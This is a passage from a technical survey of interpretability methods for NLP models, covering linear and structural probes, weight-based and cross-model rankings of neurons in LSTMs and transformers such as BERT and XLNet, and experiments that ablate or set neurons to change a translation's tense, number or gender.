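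The near-zero selectivity of their lexeme probes also shows a limit of the method. A form such as "walked" almost completely determines its lexeme, just as it determines its random label in the control task. Because the two tasks are nearly the same kind of lookup, we would expect low selectivity even if the states represent lexemes well.

Li and Subramani also changed the states directly. They added the average difference between the states of two inflections, such as *-ed* and *-ing*, to the state of a word like "jumped". Moderate changes were usually enough to make the probe predict the other inflection. However, they measured the effect on the probe, not on the text the models produced, so the experiment doesn't show that the models use this difference.

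Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) show in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that a high average can also hide systematic failures. They studied structural probes, which use the linear map of syntactic distance described above for *Derivational Probing*. They trained the probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on ordinary text and on 80,000 constructed sentences.

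Accuracy fell as linked words moved further apart and as the structure became deeper. In simple sentences, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". They made more mistakes when both nouns were singular or both plural.

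The probes still recovered syntax much better overall than the raw distances between states or a baseline that links nearby words. But this advantage disappeared in some cases, such as "The cat that the fox chases moves", where the raw distances linked the adjacent words "fox" and "chases" as well as the trained probes did.

The models may represent the correct structure despite these failures. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which may have taught the probes to prefer short distances. The models might also store syntax in a form that no linear map can recover. Or they might represent these sentences wrongly, and a low score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation applies.

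### A short checklist

1. Compare the score with the most-frequent-tag baseline and with layer 0, using the same test words.
2. Run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights above the word vectors.
3. Measure accuracy on random labels to detect an oversized probe, unless the word form already determines the real label.
4. Check whether the states being compared had access to the same words.
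5. When layers differ by a point or less, repeat the experiment with several seeds and compare description lengths.
6. Report results separately for rare words, distant links and deep structures.
7. Before claiming that the network uses a property, remove it and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

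## Ranking neurons with labelled data

A probe's accuracy is a single number for a whole layer. But a linear probe also has a separate weight for every combination of neuron and tag, and the sizes of these weights indicate which neurons it relies on. Dalvi and colleagues used the weight sizes to rank neurons and named the method Linguistic Correlation Analysis.

### A linear probe with two penalties

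Let $z_i$ be the vector of all the neurons' activations for word $i$, which has 2,000 entries in the translation encoder. For each tag $l$, the probe learns a vector of weights $\theta_l$ of the same length. It then predicts tags by logistic regression:

$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus two penalties on the weights:

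$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

The L1 penalty $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty $\|\theta\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each penalty.

The penalties matter because many neurons are correlated, and correlated neurons leave the weights undetermined. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activation and that a tag needs a combined weight of 4 on them. All three of these solutions give the same predictions:

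| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and −6 | 16 | 136 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 |

Without a penalty, training could end at any of these solutions, including the first, which makes both neurons look far more important than they are. The L1 penalty rules out the first solution but is the same for the other two. The L2 penalty is lowest for the equal split.

In practice, neurons are usually similar rather than identical. Zou noted in a talk that the L1 penalty alone tends to select one variable from a group of similar ones and ignore the others. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed combining the L1 and L2 penalties, so that strongly correlated variables tend to enter or leave the model together while unhelpful weights still shrink towards zero.

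The choice of penalty therefore affects what a high rank means. With L1 alone, one of ten similar neurons may rank near the top and the other nine near the bottom. With L2 alone, the ten share the weight, and each may rank below a less informative neuron that has no similar neurons to share with. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties because they expected to find some specialised neurons and some groups that work together.

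They chose the strengths by trying a grid of values on English POS tagging. These are some of the accuracies (%):

| | $\lambda_2 = 0$ | $\lambda_2 = 0.00001$ | $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ | $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1 = 0$ | 94.01 | 94.01 | 93.71 | 80.51 |
| $\lambda_1 = 0.00001$ | 93.41 | 93.40 | 93.09 | 80.31 |
| $\lambda_1 = 0.001$ | 82.80 | 82.80 | 82.71 | 67.00 |

Dalvi et al. (2018) chose 0.00001 for both penalties and used it for every language and task. Accuracy is 0.6 points lower than with no penalty, and almost all of the loss comes from L1. Adding the L2 penalty at this strength changes accuracy by only 0.01 points, so it may have been too weak to group correlated neurons effectively. We can't tell from accuracy alone, though, because weights can shift between correlated neurons without affecting the predictions.

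NeuroX, the toolkit that contains the method's code, computes the L2 penalty as the square root of the sum of squares. This allows the same set of solutions, but a given value of $\lambda_2$ has a different strength than in the formula. Anyone who repeats the analysis with other software would therefore need to tune the penalties again.

### From weights to a ranking

For a single tag, the ranking orders neurons by the absolute values of their weights. A large negative weight counts as much as a large positive one, since a neuron can be useful by indicating that a word is not a noun. Ranking neurons for a whole set of tags requires merging the lists for the individual tags.

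Dalvi and colleagues rank neurons using shares of "weight mass", the sum of a tag's absolute weights. They start with a small share, such as 1%, find the fewest top neurons that reach it for each tag, and put these first in the overall ranking. They then raise the share step by step and add any new neurons to the end of the list.

For example, a probe that predicts two tags from a network's five neurons might have absolute weights of (5, 3, 1, 1, 0) for nouns and (0, 0, 1, 0, 9) for determiners. Each tag's weights sum to a weight mass of 10.

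| Share of weight mass | Neurons for nouns | Neurons for determiners | Added to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 50% | 1 | 5 | 1 and 5 |
| 51–80% | 1, 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 81–90% | 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 91–100% | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 3 | 4 |

Neuron 1 covers half of the mass for nouns, and neuron 5 covers nine tenths of the mass for determiners. They enter the ranking together because the method compares weights only within a tag. Neurons 3 and 4 have equal weights for nouns, so either could come first. Neuron 3 is also useful for determiners, but this does not raise its rank.

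The order of neurons within a step of the ranking procedure is arbitrary, according to the NeuroX documentation, so the neuron ranked first isn't necessarily more important than the one ranked tenth. Every tag, however rare, also contributes at least one neuron at the first step. With 44 POS tags, the top of the ranking can therefore include the best neurons for interjections and foreign words alongside those for nouns.

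### Why the scale of the activations matters

The probe multiplies each weight by an activation, so a neuron with smaller activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Suppose neuron 2 in the toy case had the same pattern of activations, but each was ten times smaller. The probe would need a weight of 30 instead of 3 to make the same predictions, and neuron 2 would become the top neuron for nouns without carrying any more information.

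The penalties have the opposite effect. A weight of 30 incurs a large penalty, so the probe may avoid this neuron and rely on another with larger activations. Small activations can therefore raise or lower a neuron's rank, depending on how strong the penalties are and whether other neurons carry the same information.

Standardising removes this dependence. For each neuron $j$, the researcher subtracts the mean activation $\mu_j$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

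$$\tilde{z}_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

After standardisation, a weight measures how much the tag's score changes when the neuron's activation changes by one standard deviation. For example, a weight of 5 on a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.5, while a weight of 1 on a neuron with a standard deviation of 2 becomes 2, so the second neuron now ranks above the first. The penalties also treat all standardised neurons alike.

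The probe code in NeuroX uses activations without standardising them. This is probably a minor problem for LSTMs, whose hidden states always lie between −1 and 1. Transformer states have no such limits, and their variance differs greatly between layers. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), who helped develop the method, therefore recommend standardising activations before any neuron-level probing.

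### The networks and the probes' accuracy

Dalvi and colleagues applied the method to two-layer LSTMs: translation systems between English and French and from German to English, and language models trained on the source side of the same data. Unlike the translation encoders, the language models processed sentences in only one direction. They trained the probes for POS and morphological tags on 20,000 automatically tagged sentences and tested them on 4,000. The semantic tags came from a separate English dataset, with 42,000 sentences for training and 12,000 for testing.

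A ranking is only as informative as the probe behind it. The table compares the probes' accuracy (%) with the most-frequent-tag baseline:

| Tags | Baseline | Translation model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French POS | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| English POS | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| English semantic | 84.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| German POS | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
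| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |

Dalvi and colleagues write that the probes beat the baseline in every case except French POS tags with the language model. Their table contains a second exception, French morphology with the translation model, where the probe scores 88.0% and the baseline 89.5%. Their supplement repeats the 88.0%, so the figure is unlikely to be a misprint.

The French rankings are the hardest to interpret. A word list does about as well as the French probes, so their largest weights may belong mainly to neurons that help identify words. The rankings for English semantic tags and German POS tags have better support, since the translation probes beat the baseline by 5.9 and 4.3 points.

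### The neurons they found

To see what the top neurons respond to, Dalvi and colleagues coloured sentences by activation and listed the words that activated each neuron most. In the encoders of their translation models, they found neurons for several specific properties:

| Neuron | Property | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1902 | English verb form | high positive values for third person singular present ("supports"), high negative values for past forms ("misappropriated") |
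| 590 | German articles | responds to articles in running text |
| 1903 | position in the sentence | negative at the start, near zero in the middle, positive at the end |
| 1925 | months | top ten words are nine months and "presidential" |
| 1960 | negation | top words include "no", "not", "nothing", "neither" and "none" |
| 1590 | numbers | top ten words are all numerals |

It helps to use both coloured sentences and word lists. A list of the verb neuron's highest activations would contain only present-tense verbs and miss the contrast with past forms. Word lists, however, reveal exceptions that a few coloured sentences might not. For example, the negation neuron's top ten words also include "or", "whether" and "appeal", so "negation" only approximately describes its behaviour.

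The researchers found these neurons by training a probe for each property and inspecting its highest-ranked neurons. The examples therefore show that some neurons closely track a single property, but not how common such neurons are among the 2,000.

#### Focused and distributed properties

Some properties depend on more neurons than others. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many top neurons made up 25% of each tag's weight mass in the translation models. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, while full stops, adverbs such as "where" and "when", and German postpositions needed fewer than ten. Among the semantic tags, months needed only a couple of neurons and locations needed many.

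Dalvi and colleagues call the first kind of property distributed and the second focused. Distributed properties are mostly open classes, which constantly gain new words, while focused properties are mostly closed classes, which have a small, stable set of members.

This pattern may come from the labels as much as from the network. A probe can recognise months from information about twelve words, which also appear in similar contexts. It needs a much more general rule to recognise nouns, because they include thousands of words with little else in common. A focused property is therefore one that a linear probe can predict from a few neurons, but the network may still store information about months in many others. The counts also depend on the penalties, since a stronger L1 penalty concentrates the weight on fewer neurons.

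#### Neurons shared between tags

The researchers also checked which neurons ranked highly for more than one tag. Some were common to all adjective forms, while others were specific to comparatives or superlatives. In French morphological tagging, several neurons for singular or plural third-person future verbs corresponded to a single future-tense neuron in POS tagging.

Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the model represents a hierarchy of linguistic properties and distributes its neurons accordingly. The probes for part-of-speech (POS) and morphological tags do share neurons, but the labels themselves would produce some of this overlap. Every word with the morphological tag "future, third person, singular" also has the POS tag for future verbs, so the two probes have to pick out many of the same words. Shared neurons are therefore consistent with a hierarchy in the network, but would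 also appear without one.

### Pretrained models

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to four larger models: ELMo, the transformer biLM from Peters and colleagues' study, BERT, and XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict the words of a sentence in varying orders. They joined all of each model's layers, including layer 0, into one vector per word, which gave 3,072 neurons for ELMo, 7,168 for the transformer biLM, and 9,984 each for BERT and XLNet.

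They added two syntactic tasks to POS and semantic tagging. Chunking marks where short phrases begin and continue. CCG supertagging gives each word one of 1,272 labels that describe how it combines with the words around it. The label for a transitive verb, for example, specifies that the verb needs a noun phrase on each side.

#### An automatic search for the penalties

Durrani and colleagues considered choosing penalties by hand cumbersome and error-prone, so they scored each pair of values with a formula:

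$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

Here $A_t$ is the probe's accuracy with only the top 20% of neurons active, and $A_b$ is its accuracy with only the bottom 20%. $A_z$ is the accuracy of a probe without penalties, and $A_l$ is that of the penalised probe. The search therefore selects penalties that separate useful neurons from useless ones without much loss of accuracy. Because a large gap between top and bottom neurons is partly a result of this selection, it is weaker evidence that the ranking is right.

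#### How many neurons a task needs

With the penalties fixed, the researchers trained new probes on the top 1% of neurons, then the top 2%, and so on, until accuracy was within 0.5 points of a probe with access to all of them. The table shows the number of neurons they selected and its share of the model:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer biLM | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
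| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Word-level tasks need fewer neurons than syntactic tasks in every model. Model size seems to matter little, since POS tagging needs nearly as many neurons in ELMo as in BERT, which has three times as many neurons in total.

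The number of neurons needed depends heavily on the stopping rule. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of two points, the number for CCG fell to between 675 and 734 in all four models, and the transformer biLM no longer stood out. BERT then needed 250 neurons for POS tags, 600 for chunking and 698 for CCG. The order of the tasks stayed the same, but the gap between chunking and CCG became small.

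The penalties also differed between tasks. For BERT, the L1 penalty was 100 times stronger for POS tags than for CCG, which would have concentrated the POS weights on fewer neurons. But penalties can't fully explain the difference in neuron counts, because the transformer biLM had identical penalties for POS tags and chunking, and chunking still needed twice as many neurons.

The high counts for CCG may be partly due to its number of tags. Each tag adds at least one neuron at the first step, so 1,272 tags could put hundreds of neurons into the ranking at that step alone. Chunking has only 22 tags, fewer than any other task, but its neuron count is higher than that of POS tagging. This is better evidence that syntax is spread over more neurons.

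Probes on the selected neurons also had higher selectivity, which rose from 14.5 to 31.7 points for POS tagging with BERT. Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected neurons reflect the linguistic task and that the probe memorises less. But a probe with 400 inputs instead of 9,984 has far fewer weights for memorising words, so its selectivity might rise with almost any 400 neurons.

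*Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2022; journal version 2023), an extended study, replaced the two ELMo models with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a revised training procedure. In BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, probes lost at most one point when they used about 5% of the neurons for POS and semantic tags, 10% for chunking, and 15% for CCG and grammatical relations. Probes retrained on equally many random neurons lost less than three points, so the tasks did not depend heavily on the selected neurons.

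The journal study also lists individual neurons. RoBERTa has one in layer 1 that activates for superlatives such as "biggest" and "deadliest", and XLNet has one in layer 2 for countries and cities. As in the LSTMs, the labels are approximate. For example, the top five words for a BERT neuron that tracks years are "1897", "1918", "1901", "1920" and "Alam", which is not a year.

#### Shared neurons in BERT, separate ones in XLNet

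BERT and XLNet both needed about 400 neurons for POS tagging, but each tag had far fewer neurons in XLNet. Since these smaller sets add up to about the same total, they must overlap less. Durrani and colleagues therefore describe XLNet's neurons as more exclusive to particular properties, and BERT's as shared between several.

The two POS probes had the same $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so different penalties can't explain why their results differ. But the models' activations may differ in scale, in which case equal penalties don't restrict the two probes equally. Repeating the comparison with standardised activations would show how much of the difference in results remains.

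### Which layers the neurons come from

Because the probe has access to all layers at once, counting how many of the top neurons come from each layer also gives a new way to compare layers. In the 2020 study, most of the top neurons for POS and semantic tags came from the lower layers, while those for CCG came mainly from the final layers. BERT was the exception, with top neurons from every layer for every task. XLNet's layer 0 contributed almost nothing to any task.

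The journal study found a similar order. Neurons that predict a word's suffix were concentrated in the first two layers of all three models. Durrani and colleagues suggest that these layers reassemble words that the tokenizer has split into pieces. For CCG, most of the top neurons in XLNet and RoBERTa came from the final layer.

Durrani and colleagues argue that this method distinguishes layers more sharply than training one probe per layer. In the transformer biLM, separate probes had almost the same POS accuracy on layers 1, 2 and 3, but the ranking clearly favoured layer 1. The L1 penalty may partly explain this difference. Residual connections give neighbouring layers many similar neurons, and the penalty tends to keep one from each group of similar neurons. The ranking shows where the probe got its information, but the same information may also be available one layer higher.

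#### The effect of standardising

The number of top neurons in each layer also depends on the scale of the activations. In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) ranked neurons for POS tagging with the original activations and again with standardised ones. With standardisation, BERT's last layer went from contributing the fewest top neurons to being among the largest contributors. In XLNet, layer 0 went from contributing none to contributing the most, and layer 1 lost much of its lead.

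The finding that XLNet's layer 0 hardly matters for POS tags holds only when activations keep their original scale. Sajjad and colleagues call their experiment preliminary, and it covers one task and two models, but it reverses some of the clearest patterns in the layer counts.

They also note that standardising makes a neuron whose activation barely changes look as active as any other, even though it may have little effect on the network. Standardised activations are therefore better for locating information, but not for judging a neuron's importance to the network.

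#### Three languages in one model

In the journal study, Durrani and colleagues compared English, German and French in multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The top neurons were distributed similarly across the layers in all three languages. Their distribution varied slightly more between separate models for each language, which also differ in training data and method. Determiners and conjunctions again needed fewer neurons than nouns and verbs.

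Neurons for grammatical relations came mostly from layers 4 and 5, well below the final layers, where most of the neurons for CCG were found. Both tasks concern syntax, so even this study's own results don't support a general claim that syntax is in the higher layers. The probes' inputs may explain part of the difference. The probe for grammatical relations received the states of both related words, while the CCG probe received only one word's state and relied on the network to have encoded the context in it.

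### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a specific task. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six tasks, including sentiment classification and paraphrase detection, and then ranked the neurons for linguistic tags again. More of the top neurons in RoBERTa and XLNet came from the lower layers than before, but the distribution across layers changed little in BERT.

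The researchers also compared the top and bottom 5% of neurons. The table shows POS accuracy (%), with the top neurons first. Answer detection means deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Model version | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.0 / 94.9 | 96.7 / 95.3 | 96.5 / 91.2 |
| Paraphrase detection | 95.9 / 94.6 | 95.6 / 91.9 | 95.2 / 78.8 |
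| Sentiment | 95.9 / 94.2 | 95.6 / 60.4 | 95.0 / 35.2 |
| Answer detection | 96.0 / 94.6 | 95.8 / 84.3 | 94.7 / 10.3 |

After fine-tuning, the top neurons remain almost as informative as before in all three models. The bottom neurons become only slightly less informative in BERT but much less informative in XLNet, so fine-tuning removes much of XLNet's redundancy.

Durrani and colleagues describe this as neurons being "relocated" to lower layers. Their layer-by-layer probes suggest a simpler explanation, in which the upper layers lose linguistic information and the lower layers mostly keep what they had. After fine-tuning, accuracy began to fall from about layer 5 upwards in RoBERTa and XLNet, eventually by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet, while the best layers stayed within two points of the original model. In BERT, accuracy on most tasks held up until about layer 9. If the upper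 layers lost information in this way, a new ranking would select more neurons from the lower layers even if no information had moved there.

The amount of linguistic information lost also depends on the task. The upper layers kept more of it after training on paraphrases, sentence similarity and a small inference dataset than after training on sentiment, answer detection and a large inference dataset. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks rely more on linguistic knowledge. The amount of training could also matter, because their datasets are much smaller and change the model less.

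The researchers also removed six layers from each model, either the top six or the bottom six. On the large inference dataset, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without the top layers and to 61.6% without the bottom ones. BERT's fell from 84.0% to 81.2% and 78.4%, respectively. They attribute RoBERTa's larger loss to the linguistic information in its lower layers. But removing those layers also feeds the word vectors directly into layers that had never received such input, and this may disrupt RoBERTa more than BERT.

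## Ranking neurons without labels

Linguistic Correlation Analysis finds neurons only for labelled properties, and a neuron that helps a probe predict tags may matter little for translation. Dalvi and colleagues therefore developed a second ranking, Cross-model Correlation Analysis, which needs no labels. It compares networks trained separately on the same task and ranks a neuron highly if another network has a neuron that behaves almost the same way.

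### Matching neurons across networks

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the training data into three equal parts and train one network on each part, with the same settings but different random starting weights.
2. Run all three networks on the same words and record every neuron's activations.
3. Compute the correlation between each neuron in one network and every neuron in the other two.
4. Score each neuron by its highest correlation and rank the neurons by this score.

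The measure is the Pearson correlation. For two neurons with activations $x_t$ and $y_t$ on the same $T$ words, and means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$\rho(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the two neurons always rise and fall together in proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. With $\mathbb{M}_{ij}$ for neuron $j$ of network $i$, the score is

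$$\mathrm{score}(\mathbb{M}_{ij}) = \max_{i' \neq i,\; j'} \; \rho(\mathbb{M}_{ij}, \mathbb{M}_{i'j'})$$

Suppose that neuron 1 of network A tracks a word's position in the sentence, and that networks B and C have two neurons each. These are invented activations for a single sentence:

| Neuron | Sarah | bought | herself | a | book | Correlation with A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | – |
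| B1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| B2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.35 |
| C1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.93 |
| C2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00 |

A1 scores 0.97 because of its match with B1. The smaller range of B1's activations does not affect the score, because correlation does not depend on scale. This method therefore avoids the scale problem that affects rankings by probe weights when the activations are not standardised.

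C1 also tracks position, but its sign is reversed, so it doesn't count as a match under this formula. The sign of an LSTM neuron is arbitrary, because reversing it along with the weights that later layers apply to it leaves the output unchanged. If B1 had also been reversed, A1 would have scored low despite having a close counterpart in both networks. Taking the absolute value of the correlation solves this.

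### When the assumption fails

The method assumes that every network learns the properties that matter for the task and stores each one in a single neuron. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a network can also represent a property as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, which the next layer can use just as easily.

Suppose network B spreads position evenly over $k$ neurons, each of which mixes it with $k-1$ unrelated signals of equal strength. A1's correlation with any one of these neurons is then only $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.1 for a hundred. But if the mixture is a rotation of the original signals, a weighted sum of the $k$ neurons recovers position exactly.

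Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, analyse mathematically when single neurons should match single properties. They study networks trained to classify inputs that depend on a set of hidden variables. With enough neurons, the best possible network recovers the variables that matter for the classification, but in general only as linear mixtures. In one of their settings, each neuron matches exactly one variable if there are as many neurons as variables, activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations. LSTM states can be negative, so this result doesn't predict such neurons in the translation models.

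Separately trained networks may also learn somewhat different things. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared the predictions of language models that differ only in their random seed. Their predictions converged faster and more reliably on frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and content words. The study compared outputs rather than neurons, but it suggests that a ranking based on agreement could favour neurons that encode grammar over those that encode the meanings of rarer words.

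Ranking neurons by correlation can also overrate some of them. Two networks might both contain a neuron that counts words, even if neither decoder uses it much. Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether a highly correlated neuron matters.

### Removing neurons from the translation model

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking by ablating neurons (setting them to zero) and measuring how much worse the network performed. Ablating the top 50 of the translation encoder's 2,000 neurons lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 BLEU points, while ablating the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. In the language models, perplexity rose much more when they ablated neurons from the top of the ranking than from the bottom.

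The researchers also tested whether they could get a similar ranking from a single network by ordering its neurons by variance and by distance from the mean. These lists shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and removing neurons in these orders did less damage than removing them in the cross-model order. Agreement between networks therefore identifies important neurons that these simple statistics miss.

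Removing the top neurons for POS or semantic tags also damaged an English-to-French system less than removing the top neurons in the cross-model ranking, but more than removing the bottom ones. Removing semantic neurons did slightly more damage than removing POS neurons. We would expect these results if translation depends partly on the tagged properties and partly on others.

Several of the top cross-model neurons track a word's position in the sentence. A probe trained to predict position also ranked these neurons highest. Other top neurons respond to conjunctions, determiners, punctuation and relations.

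### Four ways of comparing networks

The same six researchers developed the idea further in a companion study, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2019). They trained 18 two-layer LSTM systems on United Nations documents. Three systems translated from English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three were English autoencoders. Each system was trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences for its language pair. They analyzed the 500 neurons in the top layer of each encoder.

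They compared four rankings:

- **Maximum correlation** is the score above with absolute values. A neuron needs a close match in only one other network.
- **Minimum correlation** finds the best match in each other network and takes the weakest of these. In the example above, A1's best matches are 0.97 in B and 0.93 in C, so it scores 0.93.
- **Regression** predicts a neuron from all the neurons of another network together. It can therefore detect a property that the other network spreads over many neurons.
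- **SVCCA** (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) ranks directions instead of neurons. It reduces each network's states to the directions that account for 99% of their variance, then finds combinations of these that correlate most strongly between two networks.

In an English-to-Spanish system, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points with any of the first three rankings, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. With SVCCA, removing just five directions lowered BLEU by 15 points. The most important shared information is thus more concentrated in directions than in single neurons, and matching neurons one by one works badly in that case.

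The rankings also favour different kinds of information. For the top ten neurons or directions of each ranking, Bau and colleagues measured how much of the variance in activation depends on position in the sentence and how much on the identity of the current word. Counting a neuron under a property that explains more than half of its variance gives these totals:

| Ranking | Position | Current word | Neither |
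|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum correlation | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum correlation | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Regression | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Neurons that track position in the sentence dominate the ranking when a neuron must have a match in every network. Position is a simple quantity that an encoder can store in a few neurons, and it doesn't depend on the target language. Word identity ranks higher in the two methods that combine neurons, probably because networks spread it over many neurons.

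The four remaining neurons under maximum correlation are the most interesting linguistically. Three respond to the boundaries of noun phrases, and one is active for several words after "and" or "or".

#### One neuron for tense

One neuron in an English-to-Arabic system had positive activations for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative activations for past-tense verbs such as "published". Its activation was also negative for "held", which has no *-ed* ending, so it didn't depend only on spelling. But it was weakly positive for some plural nouns, such as "videos", whose *-s* looks like a verb ending.

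Bau and colleagues found this neuron's closest match in each of the 14 other translation systems. In 13 of them, the match was among the ten best neurons for predicting tense, and in seven it was the best. Nine of the 14 correlations were negative, including the strongest (−0.69), which confirms that the absolute value matters.

The matches in two of the three autoencoders were useless for predicting tense. A network that copies English can reproduce "published" without representing it as a past-tense verb. Correlations were also fairly low for Chinese, which doesn't usually mark tense on verbs. These comparisons support the idea that networks share neurons because their tasks require similar information, not just because they receive the same words.

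Neurons that detect text inside parentheses or quotation marks show a similar pattern. In 13 of the 15 translation systems, the best such neuron ranked in the top 38 of 500 by maximum correlation. The best neurons in the other two systems ranked 85th and 228th, and were also the two least accurate detectors.

A ranking without labels can also reveal properties that nobody would have thought to label. One highly ranked neuron responded strongly to numbers at the start of a sentence, as in "31. Recognizes the important contribution…", but not to numbers elsewhere or to other opening words. It seems to detect numbered list items.

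#### Is one training run enough?

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so Bau and colleagues also ranked neurons by comparing a finished network with versions saved earlier in its training. The top 50 neurons in this ranking included 34 of the top 50 from the ranking based on other networks for English to Spanish, and 33 for English to Arabic. Two random selections of 50 neurons from 500 would share about five.

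A neuron can match its earlier version simply because it changed little, so this variant doesn't test whether a new network would learn the same thing. But in the study by Dalvi and colleagues, it approximated the full ranking much better than variance or distance from the mean did.

### Changing tense, number and gender

If a neuron controls a property of the translation, setting it to a different value should change that property. Bau and colleagues tested this on English-to-Spanish translation. To turn past tense into present, they did the following:

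1. Label the tense of the Spanish verbs and use alignment software to find the English word that corresponds to each one.
2. Find the encoder neuron whose activation at the English word best predicts the Spanish tense.
3. Set this neuron to a new value $\alpha$ at each verb they want to change, then run the decoder.
4. Count a success if the English verb now corresponds to a Spanish word in the present tense.

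The new value depends on the neuron's mean activation for the original property, $\mu_1$, and for the desired one, $\mu_2$:

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

For example, if the means are −0.3 for past and 0.2 for present, $\beta = -1$ gives a typical present-tense activation of 0.2, and $\beta = -2$ overshoots to 0.7. These are the best success rates:

| Change | Neurons set | Success (%) |
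|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67 |
| Present to past | 1 | 49 |
| Number | 5 | 37 |
| Gender | 5 | 21 |

The best setting for tense lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. Many failures were partial. When the researchers tried to turn present into past, 42% of the verbs were translated into neither tense. Setting more than five neurons didn't improve the results for number and gender. Bau and colleagues suggest that these properties are more distributed than tense.

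Some of the changes were surprisingly coherent. Setting a number neuron to 0.125 at "parties" changed the translation of "the interested parties" from *las partes interesadas* to *la parte interesada*. The article and the adjective became singular too, although the neuron was changed only at the noun. At 0.5, the output was *gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but makes no sense.

The examples in other languages are less convincing because they needed extreme values. To change "supported" to the present tense, Bau and colleagues set the tense neuron to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM's hidden states always lie between −1 and 1, so the decoder received values that the encoder could never have produced. The researchers attribute the large value for Chinese to its lack of tense marking, but this can't explain the value for French.

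The experiment shows that single neurons can influence specific features of a translation. But it doesn't test the rankings made without labels, because the researchers used labels to choose which neurons to change.

### Recurring neurons in later language models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to transformers, where they usually study a different kind of neuron. Each layer's feed-forward network maps the hidden state to a larger set of intermediate units, then back to its original size. In the studies below, a neuron is one of these units, not a dimension of the hidden state. Many of these units have an activation function that treats positive and negative inputs differently, which gives individual units a more distinct role than arbitrary directions.

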